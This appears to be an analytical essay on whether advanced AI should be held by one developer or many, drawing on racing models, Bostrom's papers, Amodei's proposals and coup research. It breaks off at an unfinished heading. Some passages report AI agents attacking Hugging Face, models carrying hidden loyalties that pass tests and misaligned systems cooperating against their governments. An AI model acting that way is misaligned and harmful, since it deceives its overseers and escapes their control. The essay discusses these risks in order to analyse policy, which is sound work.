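On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Its vague reference to future laws leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

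The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of December each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards. By the end of January 2027, each is to have basic internal standards for those safeguards and will try to have an independent board committee meet to check whether it is keeping its commitments.

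The accord distributes rule-making a little, since outsiders will examine work that the companies used to judge alone. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline.

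## The case for concentrating advanced AI

The White House Accord leaves several companies competing to build superintelligence. The three main arguments for having far fewer developers, or only one, are that competitors may neglect safety to win, that every extra holder of a superintelligence may add another chance of disaster, and that a single authority could pause development, share the benefits and prevent a war.

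### A model of racing

The argument from racing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The first developer to build a very powerful AI gains far more than those that come later.
2. Precautions take time and effort, so a developer can improve its chance of coming first by taking fewer.
3. Competitors therefore take fewer precautions than they would if they had nobody to beat.
4. Therefore, having fewer competitors makes a disaster less likely.

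*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the winner's choice of safety level sets the risk for everyone.

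Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. It is easiest to find when the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

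s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The teams get nothing in return for this risk. Since they all make the same choice, the most capable team wins, just as it would have if they had all been completely safe.

For *e* = 0.5, the model's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

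| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 1, even the weakest team could catch up with the strongest by dropping every precaution. When μ is 5, doing so would close only a fifth of the largest possible gap, so the team gains little from being reckless and the risks are much lower.

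Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak. More enmity between teams also raises the risk. If enmity (*e*) rises from 0.5 to 1 when μ is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk goes from 0 to 50 per cent for two teams and from 60 to 80 per cent for five.

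More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capability. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses complete safety, but one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. This is awkward for the frontier developers, which publish their benchmark scores and, more recently, their training losses. However, the model only covers information about capability. Developers would find it easier to agree on a higher safety standard if they could also verify one another's precautions.

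Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and common aims, and think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. But their model can't be used to estimate how safe a merged team would be, because it assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by accepting a lower score. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1 and face no risk. A real monopoly could take every precaution it knew of and still build a misaligned superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to align one. The model is therefore better evidence that racing adds danger than that a monopoly would be safe. Its percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies.

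### Whether competition can reward safety

Dario Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

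This account comes from a chief executive whose company benefits from a reputation for safety, and he gives no figures. He also admits that although a company has more influence over its competitors when it is in the lead, taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

Competition probably rewards safety that customers can see. A business whose AI agent deletes files or lies about finishing a job has good reason to switch to a more reliable one. But customers can't easily tell whether a model would try to seize power once it was capable enough, and a catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who had chosen the safest product. Competition therefore gives developers the least incentive to take the precautions that matter most in the racing argument.

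Amodei also warns that even if most frontier companies are completely safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Rules for every developer

A law could limit the damage from racing without reducing the number of developers. If every team in the model had to choose a safety level of at least 0.95, the risk could not exceed 5 per cent, however many teams there were. No team would fall behind by complying, because the others would have to comply too.

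Amodei has proposed rules of this kind twice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

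His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or use inside the company.
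- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one.
- **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block internal use matters because a developer in a race could otherwise follow every rule about releases and still use a dangerous model for its own research. Evaluators inside the company could check for this.

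Anthropic has already adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the law.

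The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when they ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Even these figures overstate the delay, since researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

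Amodei argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a lot about alignment from them. If he is right about that, a 14-day wait is useful mainly as a trial of a longer one.

It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. In September, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies supported a slowdown. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the November proposals. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University,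 told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

The racing argument therefore supports binding rules as much as it supports merging developers. Merging has an advantage if inspectors can't enforce the rules, since one company is easier to watch than ten. But inspectors would then have no other company to compare it with, and might find it hard to challenge the only organisation that understands the technology.

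### Repeated chances of disaster

Having more holders could be dangerous even if none of them were in a hurry:

1. Anyone who holds a superintelligence has some chance of causing a catastrophe, through misuse, an accident or misalignment.
2. One catastrophe is enough, because the other holders could not contain or undo it.
3. The holders' chances are at least partly independent of one another.
4. Therefore, the total risk rises with the number of holders.

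If each of *n* independent holders has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, then each avoids one with probability 1 − *p*, and they all avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 2 per cent, the total risk is 2 per cent with one holder, 9.6 per cent with five and 63.6 per cent with fifty.

By the same arithmetic, a single holder with a 2 per cent risk every year also reaches 63.6 per cent after fifty years, as the risk compounds. Concentration alone therefore can't make superintelligence safe in the long run. The holder's annual risk would also have to fall a lot over time.

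The second premise, that nobody could contain a catastrophe, may be wrong. If the other holders could use their own systems to stop nine out of ten would-be catastrophes, each holder's risk would fall to 0.2 per cent, and the total risk from fifty holders would be 9.5 per cent. That is far lower than 63.6 per cent, but still nearly five times the risk from a single holder with no one to stop it.

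Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He is right, so fifty careful holders could be safer than one careless one. But to match a single holder with a 2 per cent risk, each of the fifty would have to cut its own risk to about 0.04 per cent.

The argument also depends on whether holding a superintelligence means having its weights or only using it through an online service. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so if the service's safeguards work, one more holder of the weights may add more risk than a million customers. The argument therefore supports limiting who has the weights more strongly than it supports limiting who may use the system.

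### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom applies similar reasoning to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance. If the weapons had been easy to make, a tiny proportion of people with destructive motives would have been enough to ruin many cities. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have rediscovered it.

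The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
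- People and states have a wide variety of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

A superintelligence could itself be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. It could also do the research that leads to other such technologies, and a person who asked it for a cure might accidentally bring about the discovery of a destructive technology.

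Modest reductions in the number of dangerous people would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving that number might reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for many such weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause a disaster. Restricting access can work better at first, while a technology still requires rare skills or equipment. For example, biology laboratories could screen their staff more closely, and a few well-monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. An AI developer does something similar to the latter when it keeps its model's weights and sells access.

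Bostrom thinks lasting protection would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone would wear around their neck, which would send sound and video to an AI that looks for suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output in total.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of the remedies, because they are already well known and he wants to examine one side of the question. His paper is a good reason to take the dangers of wide distribution seriously, but it isn't enough on its own to justify global surveillance.

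Concentration also does not protect against one kind of black ball he describes, a technology that causes a disaster by accident even though everyone involved has agreed to use it. Nuclear history provides a near example. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, American scientists predicted that another bomb would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one of its ingredients would behave. Both projects were secret and controlled by a single government. If the 1945 calculation had been wrong instead, having only one project would not have prevented the disaster.

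### The unilateralist's curse

People with good motives can still cause harm with a dangerous technology. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful but hard to judge, the member who most overestimates its value will take it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one person, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

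In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. Under the same formula as before, the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

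Once a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model, nobody can take them back. If ten developers had similar models and nine decided that publication was too dangerous, the tenth could still publish.

One way to prevent this is to let only one member of the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting. But it would leave that person's own mistakes unchecked, and a vote does better. With the same errors and five people, the chance of wrongly going ahead is:

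| Who decides | Chance of taking the harmful action |
|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% |
| One person decides for all | 16% |
| A majority of the five decides | 3% |

The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good argument against letting each developer make irreversible decisions alone, but a poor argument for having only one developer. Several developers that followed a majority vote would make fewer mistakes than a single developer, provided their errors were independent and they all accepted the result. In a similar case, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. The halt lasted until a conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

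It is unclear who should vote. A vote among those able to build a superintelligence would favour going ahead, because it would leave out everyone who had decided that building one was a bad idea. It would also exclude nearly everyone the decision affects.

A rule against acting alone can also suppress useful dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The reply is weaker for a secret AI project because outsiders wouldn't know there was anything to vote on.

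### Whether the chances are independent

The figure of 63.6 per cent assumes that each holder's chance of disaster is independent of the others'. But many holders might run copies of the same model or train their models in similar ways. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may be correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models and infrastructure.

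Suppose that each holder still has a total risk of 2 per cent, but that some or all of it comes from a flaw they share:

| Holders | No shared risk | Half of it shared | All of it shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 40.1% | 2% |

In the last column, either all holders fail or none does, so a catastrophe is no more likely with fifty holders than with one. In the middle column, the risk still rises steeply with the number of holders.

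Shared flaws might explain part of the risk from misalignment. Amodei reports that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This suggests common weaknesses in the developers' methods rather than one company's bad luck. The risk of deliberate misuse is probably more independent between holders, because one holder's decision to attack doesn't depend on a flaw in another's model.

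Correlation makes a catastrophe less likely, but it could also make one worse. If all fifty systems fail together, there may be no working system left to limit the damage.

### Whether one success is enough for everyone

Having more developers also raises the chance that at least one finds a reliable way to align a superintelligence. If five laboratories each had an independent 20 per cent chance per year of finding one, the chance of at least one succeeding within a year would be 67 per cent. The others could copy the method if it were published. Amodei's case for the race to the top relies partly on companies being able to adopt each other's published safety techniques.

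A single laboratory with the same 20 per cent chance of success each year would also reach 67 per cent, but after five years. If the 2 per cent risk of catastrophe is annual too, its risk over those five years would be 9.6 per cent, the same as for five laboratories in one year. On these assumptions, having several laboratories brings success sooner without changing the balance between success and catastrophe. Several independent teams might still do better than one organisation, whose researchers could all follow the same mistaken idea.

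One laboratory's success would help everyone only if it shared its method, others could tell that the method worked, and they used it even when it was expensive. The success would also have to come before a catastrophe, because nobody could copy the method after human extinction.

Early failures are likely to be much less harmful than later ones. Today's agents have caused embarrassing and damaging incidents, and researchers have learned from them. While failures remain survivable, having several developers try different approaches could be worth the extra risk. Once a single failure could kill millions of people, the argument that each extra developer adds another chance of disaster becomes much stronger. The best number of developers may therefore fall as AI becomes more capable, although it would be hard to close or merge companies when they had become most powerful.

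### What a single authority could do

The argument from coordination concerns decisions that have little effect unless everyone follows them:

1. Making superintelligence safe and widely beneficial may require all developers to pause together, share what they gain and refrain from attacking one another.
2. Separate holders can't be relied on to do this, because each could gain by breaking an agreement.
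3. A single authority would have no rival to fear and could simply decide to do it.
4. Therefore, a single authority would be safer.

The clearest argument for concentrating advanced AI is that a company with no competitors could pause without risking its lead. A pause would only delay its work, so it could spend a year checking a model's alignment before training the next one. It could also offer the benefits to everyone, since it would have no rival to keep them from.

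Centralising advanced AI might help prevent a war, though it couldn't guarantee this. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whichever side attacked first could have destroyed the other's nuclear weapons and survived. Even if neither side wanted a war, each would have had reason to attack because it feared the other would. Two countries close to superintelligence might be in a similar position if each expected that whichever finished first would dominate the other. A single authority over both would remove that reason to attack, but trying to create one could start the war if either country expected to end up under the other's control.

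The second premise doesn't require anyone to be especially selfish. Bostrom considers an action that benefits the person who takes it but would devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He finds it plausible that a gain of less than 1 per cent of a person's income would tempt at least half of humanity to take it. AI companies have far more than 1 per cent of their income at stake, so good intentions may not be enough to sustain an agreement.

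But the third premise requires only a common authority over developers, however many there are. A government or an international body could order ten companies to pause, tax their profits and forbid them to help start a war. The coordination argument is therefore mainly a case for centralising the rules. It supports centralising development only if the authority couldn't monitor ten separate companies or make them obey.

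Whichever form it took, the authority would have to be competent. In the unilateralist model, a lone decision-maker with the best intentions takes the harmful action 16 per cent of the time. Dividing the authority among several members would help, but only with a sensible voting rule. If each of five members had a veto, the group would have a 58 per cent chance of blocking a beneficial action with a true value of +1, because one member who wrongly judged it harmful could stop it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have vetoes, as a body where this problem often arises. A council with the same rule might never agree to resume AI development after a pause, even if researchers had solved alignment.

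The authority would also have to mean well and keep meaning well. With no rivals, it could share the benefits, but nobody could make it do so. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how a project's purpose can change. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, yet they continued after Germany's defeat. The physicist Leo Szilard, whose warnings had helped start the American effort, argued for demonstrating the bomb over an uninhabited area, but the government used it on cities. After the war, many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but they had little influence.

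People can put up with some incompetence and bad faith in a government if they can replace it. Being removable is therefore the most important of the three conditions, though it would not help after an irreversible mistake. It is also the hardest to combine with the power the argument requires. To remove an authority that refused to go, outsiders would need enough power to overcome it. But an authority that had its own superintelligence, and could prevent anyone from secretly building a rival one, might be able to stop them from gaining that power.

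## The case for distributing advanced AI

Supporters of distribution most want to prevent an authority that nobody can remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the superintelligence itself. At present nobody is close to ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, but almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

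### Seizing power without human help

Dictators depend on soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks, all of whom can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their work supports the following argument for distribution:

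1. Seizing or keeping power has so far required many people to cooperate.
2. AI systems could do those people's jobs and obey whoever controlled them.
3. A few people in sole control of such systems could take power against almost everyone's wishes.
4. If people with different interests also have advanced AI, some of them can resist.

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who ran an AI company could instead give its models a hidden loyalty, secretly training them to behave normally in every test but act on that person's behalf at a chosen moment. The armed forces might then install these models in robots or command systems. AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors, so a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on, and the plotter would need to plant it only once. Auditors would struggle to find it, because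 nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights.

A few executives or officials who kept the best AI models for themselves could build up enough power to make a coup possible, even if they started without an army. They could use the models to design weapons, break into computers, plan strategy and persuade people.

Giving the public the same models would end exclusive access, but it would do little about obedient robot armies or hidden loyalties, because citizens still couldn't stop the robots and subscribers couldn't inspect the models' weights. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and government purchases of critical AI systems from several independent suppliers.

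Whether several suppliers make a country safer depends on how many of them a plotter has to corrupt. Suppose that each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of selling a disloyal model. With one supplier, the risk of a coup is 5 per cent. With three, it could be far lower or almost three times as high:

| Disloyal suppliers needed for a coup | Risk with three suppliers |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.01% |
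| At least two | 0.7% |
| Any one | 14.3% |

Adding suppliers helps if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones, and otherwise does harm. The argument about repeated chances of disaster depends on the same condition. Much of the dispute over centralisation is therefore about whether the other holders of advanced AI could contain a system that went wrong.

A defender of a single project could answer that developers could train military AI systems to refuse unlawful commands, as armies train soldiers to do. But anyone who holds the weights can retrain them to obey, so the country would still need outsiders who could check the models and had the power to act on what they found.

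Wide distribution could even help some dictators. A ruler who distrusted the army could download a capable open-weight model and use it to replace many soldiers. Spreading the weights might stop any one person from dominating the world but still leave many countries with rulers their people could never overthrow. The danger of coups is a good reason to have several groups hold advanced AI and watch one another, but a much weaker reason to give everyone the weights.

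### How likely a small group is to take control

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. A group has control in this sense if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back.

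The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment in time. The overall probability is that estimate multiplied by the chance that both assumptions hold. Someone who thought superintelligence 80 per cent likely this century, and gave researchers a 50 per cent chance of then solving alignment in time, would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent. Neither figure includes concentrations of power that nobody deliberately brought about.

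Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes, which Torges puts at 2 to 10 per cent, is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. It might do so by stealing weights, sabotaging competitors, trying a different technical approach or outspending them. The other is an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

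All of these figures depend on judgement, because Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. He then added up the midpoints of the ranges. This makes sense because only one group can end up in control, but the total is no more reliable than the midpoints. He also assumed a 70 per cent chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage, which affects almost every route. If the total is proportional to that figure, halving it to 35 per cent would reduce the total to about 12 per cent. The estimate is more useful for comparing the routes than for measuring the overall danger.

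The comparison supports some kinds of distribution and counts against others. An autocracy trying to catch up would benefit from model weights that anyone could download. An alliance between a president and one company would be harder to carry out if other companies had equally good models and refused to join. But a government can pressure all of them. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

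### Many centres of power

Even a ruler who gained power lawfully and meant well would make mistakes. Where several groups share power, critics can point out a mistake, voters can choose someone else, and neighbours can copy whichever policy worked. A ruler without rivals may not hear about the problem. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials who feared punishment reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

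A similar argument applies to values. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world. If a single authority had permanently set the world's laws that year, slavery might never have ended, because no free country would have existed to oppose it. People today presumably hold some views that their descendants will find just as shocking, and nobody knows which ones. If there are many independent societies, the better view is more likely to survive in at least one of them.

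Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, argues for distributing advanced AI widely. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on designing one AI perfectly, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has powerful AI and users check one another. He expects accidents and misuse in the plural world, but notes that people also had accidents with the printing press and the internet, and thinks nearly all technologies have improved life overall. He argues that anyone who wants a singleton must provide extremely strong evidence, because the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power.

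History supports Naam's view of dictatorship, but it is a poor guide to the choice he describes, because the world has never had a singleton. Every past dictatorship had foreign rivals, and every past dictator eventually died. An AI-backed world government would have no rivals, and might use AI to carry out its founders' wishes long after their deaths. It could therefore be worse than any past regime, which makes Naam's warning more serious.

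The record of plural systems is also mixed. The First World War began among competing powers, none of which controlled the others. More recently, the share of humanity living in a democracy has fallen from almost half in 2016 to just over a quarter, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. That figure depends heavily on how researchers classify a few large countries, since India alone has more than a sixth of the world's people. Still, the decline is evidence against the idea that plural societies reliably protect themselves.

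The good record of technology that Naam points to may also partly reflect government restraint. Governments never distributed the most destructive inventions widely, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Rod Deyo made a similar objection in a comment on Naam's essay, asking people to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison with past inventions works best if AI is like electricity and the internet, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, but less well for a superintelligence, which could carry out plans, unlike a printing press.

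The burden of proof does not clearly fall on one side. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but it may also be impossible to remove a singleton, a single actor with control over the world. Anyone who demands strong evidence before taking an irreversible step should demand it in both cases.

Most realistic arrangements lie between one AI and powerful AI for nearly everyone. Naam (2026) says in a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, that competition between several companies with closed weights is already "substantially better" than a single laboratory, and that open weights add to the benefit. The added benefit may be small. Going from one developer to four equal ones cuts the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration from 10,000 to 2,500, while going from four to forty cuts it by another 2,250. If each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe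 that nobody could contain, the total risk would be 7.8 per cent with four developers and 55.4 per cent with forty. On these crude figures, the first few competitors provide most of the protection against monopoly, but adding many more greatly increases the risk of catastrophe.

Naam would reject that last calculation, because he doubts that any developer could cause such a catastrophe. He said he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Many supporters of centralisation or prohibition do believe this, so they could share his dislike of tyranny and still reach the opposite conclusion.

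He would also like developers to check their AIs using other developers' AIs. This would work best if the systems had different faults. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects developers to train their AIs in broadly similar ways, which could give many of them the same tendency to undermine human control. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals. Having many owners would then provide much less safety than one would expect from their number.

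Some supporters of pluralism want to divide power by law as well as by competition. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, with checks and balances among all four. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it needs institutions that can already divide power. An autocracy with a superintelligence would have no reason to adopt it.

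### Defence against attackers who have AI

Wide access could also help people protect themselves. Cotra compares the situation to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair flaws that other people's AI could discover, and auditors may need it to catch frauds that are too fast and numerous for people to follow. The argument for distribution goes as follows:

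1. Attackers will eventually get capable AI, whether they steal it, build it or wait for it to become cheap.
2. Defenders with equally capable AI can find and repair weaknesses first.
3. The weaknesses belong to so many people and organisations that no central body could repair them all.
4. Wide access therefore prevents more harm than it causes.

The second premise concerns the offence–defence balance, which is how hard something is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect. If a burglar can open a door with a £10 tool and the owner would have to spend £1,000 to stop him, the balance favours offence. New technology can shift the balance either way.

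Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance can also change when both sides simply become more capable. A simple example shows how. Suppose that a program has 100 security flaws, that each side independently finds some share of them, and that defenders repair every flaw they find. An attacker can then use only the flaws that the defenders missed:

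| Share attackers find | Share defenders find | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 45 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |

When attackers and defenders have equally good AI, improvements in it help attackers at first and defenders later, because a program has a limited number of flaws. Defenders do best when their AI is better than the attackers' and worst when it is inferior. If the alternative is that only criminals and spies have strong models, this supports Naam's claim that "democratization" is the best way to help people secure their own sites. But it more strongly supports giving defenders strong models first.

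Finding a flaw is also easier than getting rid of it. A software company may write a fix within a day, while a hospital that uses the program may take months to install it. The published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Some factory equipment can't be updated at all. A sudden improvement in public models could therefore make computer systems less safe for a while, even if it made them much safer in the end.

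Biological weapons are harder to defend against because human immune systems can't be updated remotely, as software can. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine that December, after a large trial. An outbreak whose cases double every week would grow from ten cases to more than a million in seventeen weeks. Even if AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate billions.

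Extra defenders are less useful in biology too. Millions of organisations have software to protect, and each can use its own AI to help protect it. Few people have a good reason to ask how to alter a virus, and most of them work for institutions that could vouch for them. If a model gave this ability to a million more people, hardly any would improve defences, but a single attacker could start an epidemic that spread without further effort.

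The attacker's job is not easy either. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas a computer criminal may need only a laptop. Some defences work even against a disease nobody has identified yet, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and regular testing of waste water. If governments used these widely, defenders might gain the advantage. However, a developer can release a model to the public in a day, while fitting new equipment in buildings takes years.

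Wide access to AI that finds software flaws is therefore much easier to justify than wide access to AI that designs viruses, but a general-purpose model may be good at both. A developer can try to block the biological requests and allow the others, but only if it hasn't released the model's weights. The balance between attack and defence is also unknown for many future weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions drone swarms, nanotechnology, and technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated.

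Public access offers less protection against the frontier developers. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in ability, which makes it hard for any of them to overpower the rest. But if an intelligence explosion widened the gap and the leader kept its newest systems secret, everyone else would have to defend themselves with models well behind the best, however many people had access to them.

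### When nobody needs people's work

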